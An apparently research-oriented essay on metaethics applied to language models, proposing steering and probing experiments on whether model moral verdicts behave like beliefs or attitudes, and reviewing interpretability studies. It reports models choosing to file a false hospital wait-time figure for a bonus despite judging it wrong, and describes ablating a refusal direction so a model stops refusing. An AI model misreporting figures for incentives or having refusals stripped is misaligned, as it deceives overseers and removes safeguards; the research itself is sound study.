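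Hybrid theorists accept that beliefs and attitudes are distinct and say that a moral judgment includes both. Calling a car a rust-bucket says that it is rusty and also expresses contempt for it. On a hybrid theory, "Cruelty is wrong" similarly expresses a belief about cruelty and an attitude towards it.

### Predictions for a model

Suppose researchers could change a model's verdict on one act from "acceptable" to "wrong" without changing anything else in the model. The theories make different predictions about whether the model would then be less likely to choose the act.

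| What a moral judgment is | What makes it motivate | Does the choice change under a goal unrelated to morality? | Does it change under the goal of acting rightly? |
|---|---|---|---|
| An attitude | Nothing more | Yes | Yes |
| A belief (externalism) | A separate desire to act rightly | No | Yes |
| A belief (Smith) | Coherence | Yes, if the model is coherent | Yes |
| A besire | Nothing more | Yes | Yes |
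| A belief and an attitude (hybrid) | The attitude | Only if the steering reaches the attitude | Yes |

"Yes" means only that the act becomes less likely, since a strong goal can still outweigh the verdict. Three theories predict the same pair of answers, so no result could single out noncognitivism.

### How the experiment would work

In *Principled Under Pressure*, Reblitz-Richardson (2026) tested whether open models act on their own moral judgments. In one scenario, the model plays Dana, who works in a hospital's administration office. The average emergency-room wait is 38 minutes, and the state pays the hospital a bonus if the average is below 30. In the original version, Dana can enter 38, enter a false 29, or ask for an extension.

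In this experiment, reporting 29 minutes should not be a lie. Suppose the rules allow hospitals to count from a patient's arrival, which gives 38 minutes, or from registration, which gives 29, and the model thinks either method is acceptable. Researchers would then steer it towards judging that counting from registration is wrong. This gives a clearer prediction than making a wrong act seem acceptable, because someone who no longer objects to an act may still have no reason to do it.

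1. **Fix the goal.** The model's instructions tell Dana to win the bonus, to finish the form by noon, or to do whatever is morally right. Nothing else in the scenario changes. The instructions shouldn't mention honesty, because a model with that goal could respond to facts about the figures without consulting its moral verdict.
2. **Steer the verdict.** Researchers compare the model's activations for acts it judges wrong and acts it judges acceptable in other scenarios. They add the difference while the model reads about counting from registration, and adjust its strength until the model's probability of calling this method wrong, when they ask in a separate run, rises from 10% to 80%.
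3. **Steer a matching fact.** In other runs, they steer the model towards thinking that the state pays only below 25 minutes. They adjust the strength until the probability it gives to 29 earning the bonus falls from 90% to 20%, which is the same 70-point change. This shows how an ordinary belief affects the model's choices.
4. **Measure the choice.** The model picks an option by letter, with the options in a different order each time, and researchers record the probability it gives to filing 29. They should ask for the verdict in the same way. Reblitz-Richardson's main comparison let models reason before judging but not before acting, and this alone produced some difference between the two.

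The steering could change Dana's choice for reasons unrelated to the verdict. Steering along a random direction of the same length would show how much an arbitrary disturbance changes the choice. Researchers should also check that the model still represents the rules as allowing both methods and Dana as facing no punishment, because a change in either could explain a different choice.

Another possibility is that the steering makes the model more wary of anything objectionable. *Disambiguating Moral Circuits and Moral Features in Language Models* (2026) tests whether components that affect moral answers respond to moral content, to any kind of normative judgment, or to a cue word. Its comparison cases include a rude remark and a risky shortcut. If steering towards "rude" or "risky" had the same effect on Dana's choice as steering towards "wrong", the result would concern evaluation in general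 rather than moral evaluation in particular.

The direction might also make the model less likely to act. To rule this out, half of the runs could have the office computer file 29 automatically unless Dana changes it. A reluctance to act would make 29 more likely in these runs, whereas a motive to avoid the method would make it less likely.

### What the results might look like

These invented numbers show how likely the model might be to file 29 under each goal.

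| Goal | No steering | Fact steered | Verdict steered: motivates by itself | Verdict steered: needs the goal | Verdict steered: some of each |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Win the bonus | 90% | 55% | 60% | 90% | 80% |
| Finish by noon | 50% | 50% | 20% | 50% | 40% |
| Do what is right | 50% | 50% | 15% | 15% | 15% |

Steering the fact lowers the probability by 35 points when Dana wants the bonus and has no effect otherwise, as we would expect of a belief. If the verdict works like a belief, it too should matter only under the goal it bears on, so steering it would lower the probability by 35 points when her goal is to do what is right and have no effect under the other goals. If the verdict motivates by itself, steering it would lower the probability by at least 30 points under every goal. Mixed drops of 10, 10 and 35 points could come from a hybrid state, or from a weak wish to act rightly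 that the model has in addition to its instructions.

Steering might also change the model's verdict without affecting its choice under any goal, including the goal of acting rightly. In that case, the steering has probably changed what the model says about wrongness but not what it relies on when it acts. This is a real risk because Ying and colleagues found that steering along a readable truth direction could fail to improve a model's answers.

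Real effects would probably be much smaller than these. Reblitz-Richardson compared scenarios with an incentive to misbehave to otherwise similar ones without one. Even in the models that showed an effect, the incentive widened the difference between acting and judging by only 2 or 3 percentage points. A serious test would therefore need hundreds of scenarios.

### From a description to a verdict

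Nobody seems to have run this experiment, but several studies cover parts of it. Some examine how a model judges an act from its description, and others examine how that judgment affects what the model does. The two are easy to confuse. For instance, *On the Context Sensitivity of LLM Moral Judgment* (2026) measures the probability that a model picks "I kill the leader" over "I refuse to kill the leader", which is a choice of action. Yu and colleagues, by contrast, steered models along directions for care, fairness and the other moral foundations, and measured changes in moral judgments.

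In *Decoded but Unused* (ICML workshop, 2026), Konrad, Tanyel and Ayvaz took 100 moral dilemmas from *Game of Thrones* and *Attack on Titan* and presented each in sympathetic, condemning and neutral versions. They then compared how strongly Google's Gemma-3-4B favoured "Yes" over "No" when judging the act, both before and after instruction tuning, the further training that turns a text predictor into an assistant.

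A probe distinguished the sympathetic version from the condemning one with 92% accuracy in the pretrained model and 97% in the tuned one. But the sympathetic version raised the log odds of "Yes" by only 0.04 in the pretrained model, which could easily be chance. In the tuned model it raised them by 12.18, which multiplies the odds by nearly 200,000.

Konrad and colleagues also compared the direction that separated the two tellings with the direction that favours "Yes" over "No". At layer 25, the cosine between them was about 0.04 in the pretrained model and 0.31 in the tuned one, an 8.4-fold increase. To check that the tuned model used this information, they copied its activations from one telling into a run on the other. Copying from the condemning version to the sympathetic one recovered 89% of the difference in verdict, and copying the other way recovered 52%. They conclude that the pretrained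 model already had a representation of moral framing, and that tuning changes how the model uses it.

The pretrained model's result is hard to interpret. A pretrained model continues text, so its "Yes" and "No" may not be answers to the question. The ratio of 8.4 also comes from dividing by a number close to zero, and comparing each model at its own best layer gives a ratio of about 6. Ten tuned models showed similar shifts, but there was only one pretrained model for comparison. The probe also detected how someone told the story, which a model could pick up from the narrator's tone without judging the act.

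If their interpretation is right, a pretrained model can represent something morally relevant that doesn't affect its verdicts, let alone its actions. Their experiment didn't test the models' actions, so it doesn't show whether the tuned model's verdicts motivate action.

### From a verdict to a refusal

Chatbots learn to refuse harmful requests, so refusal is a convenient example of an act that might depend on a verdict. *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* (Zhao, Huang and colleagues, 2025) found two directions in three chat models: a harmfulness direction at the last token of the user's request, and a refusal direction at the last token of the template that follows it, just before the model replies. The two had a cosine of only about 0.1 in Llama 2. *HARC* (2026) likewise found that the directions diverge most in the late layers of Llama-3.1-8B, and reported a similar structure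 in five model families.

Steering along the harmfulness direction made Llama 3 refuse up to 94% of harmless requests, and steering along the refusal direction made it refuse 100%. To test whether steering also changed the model's assessment of a request, Zhao and colleagues added a question asking whether the request could cause harm, which the model had to answer with "Certainly" or "No". In Qwen2, the harmfulness direction changed the answer for harmless requests from "No" to "Certainly". The refusal direction generally left the answer at "No", so it changed what the model did without changing its assessment.

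This is close to the steering step in the Dana experiment, and in Llama 3 changing the model's assessment changed what it did. But Zhao and colleagues didn't vary the model's goal, and the effect on refusal was much weaker in Qwen2 and Llama 2. Whether a request could cause harm is also mostly a factual question. An externalist and an expressivist can agree that the model came to believe the request was dangerous and refused because its training had made it avoid helping with dangerous things.

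*Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows* (Reblitz-Richardson, 2026) examined a broader set of moral directions than harm alone. The main test swapped activations between matched requests in the 7-billion-parameter OLMo-3. Swapping only the part along 16 moral directions reproduced 66% of the full swap's effect on the model's moral judgment and 24% of its effect on refusal. Removing the refusal direction entirely cut refusals from 25% to zero, while accuracy on moral judgments fell only from 75% to 73%.

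OLMo-3 without its refusal direction is a little like the externalist's amoralist, since it still judges as before but no longer acts on its judgments. In Llama-3.1-8B, by contrast, refusal depended on broad moral content about as much as judgment did, and removing refusal lowered the accuracy of the model's moral judgments from 75% to 60%. This fits a besire or hybrid theory better, because judging and refusing seem to rely partly on the same thing. The evidence is preliminary, since the OLMo-3 result rests on 42 pairs of requests and the statistical test of the difference between judgment and refusal was inconclusive.

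Hu, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *The Straight and Narrow*, also changed models' behaviour by adding moral directions. Using Llama-3.1 models, they built the directions from pairs of sentences, such as one about helping animals out of compassion and one about ignoring them out of apathy. Adding these directions when a moral violation was detected reduced both harmful answers and mistaken refusals. So moral directions can affect conduct, but a direction built from descriptions of kind and unkind behaviour may make a model act more kindly without changing any of its verdicts.

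### When judgment and action come apart

*Principled Under Pressure* compares a model's verdicts with its choices, without steering the model. It asks the model which option Dana should choose, then, in a separate run, has it act as Dana. OLMo-3 judged the honest entry right but entered the false 29 in 20 of 32 runs when acting as Dana. Among scenarios chosen because the model sometimes misbehaved, it usually took the option it had judged wrong in 19%, compared with 10% when the incentive to misbehave was removed. This difference is borderline significant, but it is clearer on a finer measure that uses the model's probabilities.

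This need not worry an internalist, because the thief who needs money also acts against his judgment. In both models that showed the gap, reasoning about the stakes before acting moved the model's choice back towards its own judgment. Smith would expect this of an agent that becomes more coherent as it reflects. But in scenarios where following a written rule harmed someone absent, reasoning moved OLMo-3 towards the rule. So reasoning may have been moving it back towards the rules it had been given, which agreed with its judgment in most scenarios.

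A gap between moral judgment and action can also have nothing to do with motivation. In *The Judgment-Consequence Gap* (2026), models judged a patient responsible for his condition but refused to give him lower priority for treatment. Apparently they judged that unfair, and so acted on one moral judgment instead of another. The Dana experiment therefore needs to steer the model's overall verdict on an option, not its view of one consideration.

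### Which pairs of views would a result exclude?

Whether a moral judgment is a belief doesn't determine how it affects action, because that also depends on how beliefs and attitudes motivate. *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction* (2021) similarly argues that moral realism alone would not guarantee that a superintelligent system behaves well. Such a guarantee would also require a form of cognitivism on which the system could learn the moral truth and a form of internalism on which knowing it compels the system to act.

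Suppose the verdict affects Dana's choice only when the goal is to act rightly. This counts against besires and against an attitude that motivates by itself. It fits externalism, and it also fits a hybrid theory if the steering missed the attitude. Smith could say that the model is incoherent. An expressivist would have to say that this model has no genuine moral judgments, only beliefs about what people call wrong, as internalists say of the amoralist. Expressivists could say this whatever state researchers found, so the result couldn't refute internalism about people, though it would make it hard to maintain that this model disapproves of anything.

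If the model's moral verdict affects its choice whatever goal it is given, that result fits noncognitivism, but it also fits Smith's theory, besire theories and hybrid theories. An externalist can also explain it by saying that training gave the model a standing desire to act rightly, which remained when the model was instructed to win the bonus.

Researchers could test this last reply by looking for the wish in the model's activations. They could compare activations under instructions to act rightly and instructions to ignore morality, remove the direction that separates them, and check that the model's moral verdicts remain. If all the verdicts then stopped affecting choices, a single wish had probably been responsible for their effects, as the externalist supposes. If they still affected choices, the views of Smith, the noncognitivist and the defender of besires would all remain possible,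 and researchers might need to examine how the verdicts respond to reasons to tell these views apart.

The answer may also depend on which version of a model researchers test. Meta's Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Tulu 3, from the research institute Ai2, start from the same pretrained weights. Reblitz-Richardson found that incentives widened the difference between judgment and action in Meta's version but had no detectable effect in Tulu 3. If verdicts likewise motivated only one version, an externalist could point out that later training determined whether the same learned morality came with a motive. An internalist could answer that only the motivated version makes moral judgments. Tulu 3 already showed no gap after the first stage of its tuning, so researchers could run the steering test on copies saved at each stage to find when a verdict starts to affect what the model does.

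## Would their origins or internal structure tell the views apart?

Most results of steering a model's moral verdicts could fit several rival theories, because each can explain how a verdict affects action. Researchers could also study where the verdicts come from and how the model stores them. If people pass on attitudes when they moralize, a model's moral verdicts might depend on different evidence from its factual ones. Desires seem to have a simpler structure than beliefs, which could affect how a model represents moral doubt and denial.

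### What explains a model's moral verdicts?

Explanationists would ask whether the best explanation of a model's verdict that cruelty is wrong mentions wrongness or only people's attitudes to cruelty. The model learned its verdict from text, so the answer depends on why people wrote what they did.

Researchers could use invented customs to run a small version of an experiment they can't run on history, in which people's attitudes are changed. They would further train a model that already understands the word "wrong" on made-up documents about 200 customs. Half of the customs would hurt someone. Independently, people in the documents would admire those who practise half of the customs and shun those who practise the rest. For instance, "tolking" a neighbour might leave him with burns, although everyone in the documents cheers the tolkers. No document would use "wrong" or any similar word.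 The researchers would then ask the model whether each custom is wrong.

They also need a factual comparison, such as 200 invented plants. Half make people ill, and people in the documents treat half as dangerous, regardless of which ones cause illness. The model then judges which plants are poisonous. The results might look like this invented example.

| What the documents describe | Model calls the custom wrong | Model calls the plant poisonous |
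|---|---|---|
| Harm, and people are against it | 90% | 95% |
| Harm, and people are in favour | 60% | 85% |
| No harm, and people are against it | 40% | 15% |
| No harm, and people are in favour | 10% | 5% |

For customs, harm raises the average by 50 points, from 25% to 75%, and hostile attitudes raise it by 30, from 35% to 65%. For plants, the corresponding differences are 80 and 10 points. The model's moral verdicts would then depend more on what people feel than its factual verdicts depend on what people think.

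A realist could still treat the 30-point difference as ordinary inference. If everyone shuns the people who practise a custom, perhaps the custom does some harm that the documents leave out. To test this, the researchers could add that everyone involved knows all the consequences and check whether the difference shrinks.

If harm made no difference, that would be a problem for a naturalist realist who thinks people learn "wrong" by responding to a natural feature such as causing pain, since this model would have learned to apply the word to new customs in some other way. If only harm mattered, the result would fit her view, but it would also fit Blackburn's, since on his account beliefs about pain produce disapproval. So the experiment could show whether a model merely repeats prevailing opinion, but not whether a model that responds to harm has a belief or an attitude.

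### The case of mathematics

Dependence on the environment is also a poor test of belief in general, because mathematical beliefs lack it. Believing that 391 is composite (it is 17 × 23) is as clear a case of belief as any, but the number doesn't cause the belief, because numbers don't cause anything.

Researchers could therefore add documents in which everyone treats 391 as prime. A model that can multiply has a reason to reject this, but it may not, since Krestnikov's small models learned a consistent mistake about as readily as the correct method. A moral verdict could resist opinion in the same way. A model that accepts that hurting people for fun is wrong, and learns that tolkers hurt people for fun, has a reason to condemn tolking even if everyone approves of it. If the model's moral verdicts resisted opinion about as well as its arithmetic did, the lack of causal tracking would not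 be a reason to deny that they are beliefs. But quasi-realists also have an account of how moral conclusions follow from moral premises, so they could expect this result too.

Realists who think moral facts are neither natural nor causal would reject the whole test. Golub counts David Enoch and William FitzPatrick among them. They can agree that the pain of tolking explains the model's verdict, because on their view wrongness depends on features like pain but adds no causal influence of its own. No set of documents could vary the wrongness while keeping everything else the same. They would say the experiment was about how the model arrived at its verdicts, not what the verdicts are about.

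Frank Jackson's realism also fits the test badly, although he thinks moral properties are natural. Golub explains that, for Jackson, moral words get their meaning from an idealized version of our everyday moral theory, not from causal relations between the words and the world. A model learns "wrong" largely from how people connect it with "cruel", "unfair" and "blame", which is close to learning that theory. On Jackson's view, the model's moral words could be about real properties even if nothing like wrongness had ever caused it to use them.

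### How sure, and how wrong?

Someone can be almost certain that taking the last biscuit is slightly wrong, and only suspect that eating meat is very wrong. Michael Smith argued in 2002, in a paper reprinted as *Evaluation, Uncertainty, and Motivation* (2009), that noncognitivists can't account for this. Moral judgments vary in certitude, which is how confident a person is, and in importance, which is how good or bad she thinks the thing is. They also vary in robustness, which is how well her confidence survives new information and further thought.

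Desires vary in strength, and their strength can be more or less stable. Stability can represent the robustness of a moral judgment, but strength then has to represent both certitude and importance. A middling desire could therefore reflect either certainty about a minor wrong or doubt about a serious one. Cognitivists can avoid this problem by treating certitude as confidence in a belief and importance as part of what the person believes.

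Lenman (2003), in *Non-Cognitivism and the Dimensions of Evaluative Judgement*, describes a remedy that Smith considered and rejected. A person who values something might desire to desire it, so there would be two desires, each with its own strength. But it seems arbitrary which strength is certitude. A strong desire to have a weak desire would also always outweigh a weak desire to have a strong one, whereas in practice great confidence about a small matter sometimes outweighs faint suspicion about a grave one, and sometimes the reverse.

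Lenman's own answer adds an ordinary belief, as does the one in Ridge (2003), *Certitude, Importance and Robustness for Non-Cognitivists*. On Ridge's version, someone who thinks honesty is good favours whatever a certain kind of advisor would recommend and believes that this advisor would recommend honesty. Certitude is her confidence in that belief, and importance is how strongly she thinks the advisor would approve. Ridge still counts this as noncognitivism because people can favour very different advisors, so no particular belief is essential to moral judgment. He concedes that doubt about whether one favours the right kind of advisor is harder to explain, but thinks few ordinary moral doubts are of this kind. Lenman's version replaces the advisor with an improved version of the person herself.

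In *Normative uncertainty for non-cognitivists*, Sepielli (2012) looks for the extra structure in the attitude. As Beddor explains in *Fallibility for Expressivists*, someone might approve strongly of blaming people mildly for taking the last biscuit, and approve moderately of blaming them severely for eating meat. The strength of the approval represents certitude, and the severity of the blame represents importance. Schroeder used much the same structure to account for the different places "not" can go in a moral judgment. Sepielli argues that any noncognitivist theory with a chance of solving the Frege-Geach problem can also meet Smith's challenge.

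Staffel (2019), in an abstract on PhilPeople, adds that expressivists need more than an attitude with enough dimensions. They must also defend rational constraints on its degrees. Someone who is 80% sure that eating meat is wrong should be 20% sure that it isn't, and it is doubtful that desires obey any such rule. Beddor therefore follows Gibbard in using plans, which are subject to rational constraints like those on beliefs. It is incoherent to plan to spend the afternoon at the library and also plan to stay at home, although one can easily want both. On Beddor's account, a person's certainty that eating meat is wrong is the degree to which she plans to blame people for eating it. He draws on an argument by Simon Goldstein that degrees of planning should obey the laws of probability.

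Beddor's account also helps with Ada, who wanted to say that even the commitments she would never give up might be wrong. She can be less than fully committed to blaming people for something, even supposing her view of it would survive every improvement. Beddor compares her to someone torn between becoming a surgeon and becoming a philosopher, who would not be helped to decide by any further information.

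Ridge (2018), in *Normative certitude for expressivists*, gives up the search for structure. He rejects his own later theory, which measured certitude by strength of motivation, partly because of an objection by Krister Bykvist and Jonas Olson. On that theory, someone who falls in love would suddenly become less sure of all her moral views, because her strong new desires make her moral desires relatively weaker. Ridge now thinks that confidence in any claim is roughly a willingness to take risks on it, which is a fact about the whole person rather than one of her states. Quasi-realists can then say the same about moral confidence as realists do. One difficulty, which James Dreier raised for both sides, is saying what would count as winning a bet on a basic moral claim.

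### A confidence dimension

A model's activations might show whether moral and factual confidence have a common representation. Researchers would first train a probe to distinguish factual claims the model is sure of from those it is unsure of, using how consistently it answers when they reword the question. They would then apply the probe to moral claims chosen so that certitude and importance vary separately:

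- sure and grave: torturing someone for fun is wrong
- sure and minor: taking the last biscuit without asking is wrong
- unsure and grave: eating meat is very wrong
- unsure and minor: telling a white lie about a haircut is slightly wrong

The researchers would have to check that the model's own confidence fits these labels. A cognitivist expects the factual probe to give similar readings for the first two claims and similar but lower readings for the last two. If moral judgment were only disapproval of varying strength, the model would have one dimension for both features and might confuse the second claim with the third. Ridge's 2018 view fits the cognitivist's prediction, as does a version of Beddor's on which plans are a kind of belief about what one will do. Sepielli's view and the version of Beddor's on which planning is a distinct state both allow a separate direction for moral confidence.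 The result cognitivists hope for would therefore rule out only the simplest expressivism.

A single merged dimension would be harder for cognitivists to explain, but it might just reflect poor data. For example, *Representational alignment yields generalizable safety in language models* (2026) builds a reference for human moral opinion from 251,334 crowd-sourced judgments by combining a judgment score with an agreement score. That is reasonable for measuring how typical an act is of its moral category. But an act that everyone finds slightly bad could get the same value as one that some people find appalling and others find fine, so this test would need to keep the two scores separate.

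*Right or Wrong, Models Comply* (2026) tested how readily models gave way when the prompt cited an authority or a majority. Moral questions scored 3 to 6 percentage points higher than factual ones on its measure of vulnerability. Among answers given with more than 90% confidence, the gap was wider, at 41.2% for moral questions and 19.3% for factual ones, but this comparison covered only six models and wasn't statistically significant (p = 0.078). So moral answers may be less robust than factual ones held with equal certitude. A cognitivist can explain such a gap by saying that other people's opinions are better evidence in ethics, where there is less to check them against. An expressivist can say that people pick up attitudes from one another.

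Moral doubt may also be ambivalence, in which a person's own attitudes pull in opposite directions, rather than low confidence. *Attitudinal Ambivalence* uses this account to defend noncognitivism. It suggests that a model's moral doubt should resemble its representation of conflict more than its doubt about a city's population. Reblitz-Richardson trained probes on 15 kinds of dilemma, such as a nurse who gives a dying patient an unapproved painkiller. Directions for the two conflicting moral concerns explained part of each dilemma's direction, 2.7 times as much as directions for mismatched concerns did, but most of that direction was specific to the conflict. However, the probes separated dilemmas from neutral sentences, so they may detect that a text describes a conflict rather than that the model is ambivalent.

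### "Not wrong" and "undecided"

Negation exposed the weakness of early truth probes. Those trained on affirmative statements, such as "Paris is in France", often failed on negated ones, such as "Paris is not in Spain". Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler (2024), in *Truth is Universal*, explained this with two truth directions. Along the general direction G, true statements lie on one side and false ones on the other, with or without a "not". Along the polarity-sensitive direction P, the order reverses for negated statements. They approximated a statement's activations as

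average for the topic + τG + τpP,

where τ is 1 for a true statement and −1 for a false one, and p is 1 for an affirmative statement and −1 for a negated one.

If G is the first coordinate, P is the second and the topic average is zero, the four possibilities are:

| Statement | Position | Score with weights (1, 1) |
|---|---|---|
| Paris is in France | (1, 1) | 2 |
| Paris is in Spain | (−1, −1) | −2 |
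| Paris is not in Spain | (1, −1) | 0 |
| Paris is not in France | (−1, 1) | 0 |

A probe trained only on the first two statements learns the weights (1, 1), which give the other two the same score. The first coordinate alone is enough to classify all four as true or false. In LLaMA3-8B, G separated true from false statements with an AUROC of 0.98. It also worked on German translations and on statements joined by "and" or "or".

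Newer models have replaced those Bürger and colleagues studied, and later work has qualified their account. *Probing the Geometry of Truth* trained probes on affirmative statements about six topics and tested them on the negated versions. The probes failed on every topic in Llama-2-7B but did better than chance on every topic in Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, so the second direction may interfere less with probes in more capable models. Ying and colleagues also found enough shared directions to suggest that two dimensions are too few for truth as a whole, though two still explain neatly what "not" does.

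Researchers could test whether a model reuses this structure for moral claims by estimating G and P from factual statements and then checking where "Cruelty is wrong", "Cruelty is not wrong", "Kindness is wrong" and "Kindness is not wrong" fall. If it does, "Cruelty is wrong" and "Kindness is not wrong" should lie on the true side of G. A direction that responded to pleasant subjects would instead group the two sentences about kindness. This test would also avoid the ambiguity in the labels of Ying and colleagues' ethical items. Cognitivists and quasi-realists both expect reuse, because both think "not" works the same way in ethics as elsewhere.

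Unwin's problem provides a more demanding test. Jon may think lying is not wrong, or he may have no opinion. A model that stored only disapproval would store none in either case, so the two states would look the same. A system that separates them should give the following readings along G.

| The model's view of an act | "It is wrong" | "It is not wrong" |
|---|---|---|
| It is wrong | high | low |
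| It is not wrong | low | high |
| Undecided | middle | middle |

Whistling is a good example of an act that is not wrong. For the undecided row, researchers need acts on which the model has no settled view, which are harder to find. Developers often train chatbots not to take sides on controversial questions, so a chatbot that declines to answer may still lean one way. The researchers would also need a factual question for comparison, such as whether the number of stars in the Milky Way is even.

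A model that distinguished "not wrong" from "undecided" would count against the simple disapproval view, but not against Schroeder's theory or Dreier's repair of Gibbard's, which both allow for the distinction. If a model made the distinction for factual claims but not for moral ones, cognitivists would have more to explain. They might reply that the model's moral beliefs are crude, but that would be hard to defend if the model reasoned well about morality.

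### What is left after erasing the shared part

These tests look for what moral and factual verdicts have in common. Researchers could instead remove factual truth from the activations, following Ying and colleagues' erasure method, and then train a new probe on moral verdicts. If the probe still works, some of what the model represents about moral verdicts is not part of how it represents factual truth. That part might be specific to morality, or it might be approval, which people also feel toward meals and films.

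To find out, researchers could build an approval direction from praise and complaints in restaurant and film reviews, which contain few moral words, and compare it with the new probe by Mahalanobis cosine similarity, since ordinary cosines can mislead. They would also need to rule out two simpler explanations:

- **Emotional charge.** Reblitz-Richardson couldn't exclude this as the source of the component that moral subjects share. Charge is the same for strong praise and strong condemnation, whereas approval has opposite signs, so a balanced set of both would separate them.
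- **Cue words.** The remainder might respond only to the word "wrong" or "morally". *Disambiguating Moral Circuits and Moral Features in Language Models* located its moral components with 73 pairs of sentences ending in "is morally" and used 32 descriptive pairs as controls. This test would need similar controls, along with moral verdicts in varied wording.

If the remainder passed these checks and lined up with approval, the result would suit expressivists, but others expect it too. Hybrid theorists might even claim the best fit, with the shared part as the belief and the remainder as the attitude. Some realists also expect it. On a sentiment-based realism, an act is wrong if informed and impartial people would disapprove of it. A judgment about that is an ordinary belief about people, but a model would naturally represent it using whatever it uses to represent approval. Other cognitivists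 can point out that people usually disapprove of what they believe is wrong, so a model learns to associate the two.

Finding no remainder wouldn't refute expressivism either. On Schroeder's theory, factual and moral judgments are both states of being for something, so the attitude would be in the part that the researchers erased. The result would count more against an expressivist who thinks moral judgment is a distinct kind of disapproval, because she expects moral judgments to have something that factual judgments lack.

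Researchers might try to tell hybrid theory from sentiment-based realism by telling the model that well-informed, impartial people approve of a custom it condemns. If the model's verdict is a belief about what such people would feel, the verdict should change, whereas an attitude might not. But Lenman's expressivist could also change her mind, because her disapproval rests on a belief about what a better-informed version of herself would want.
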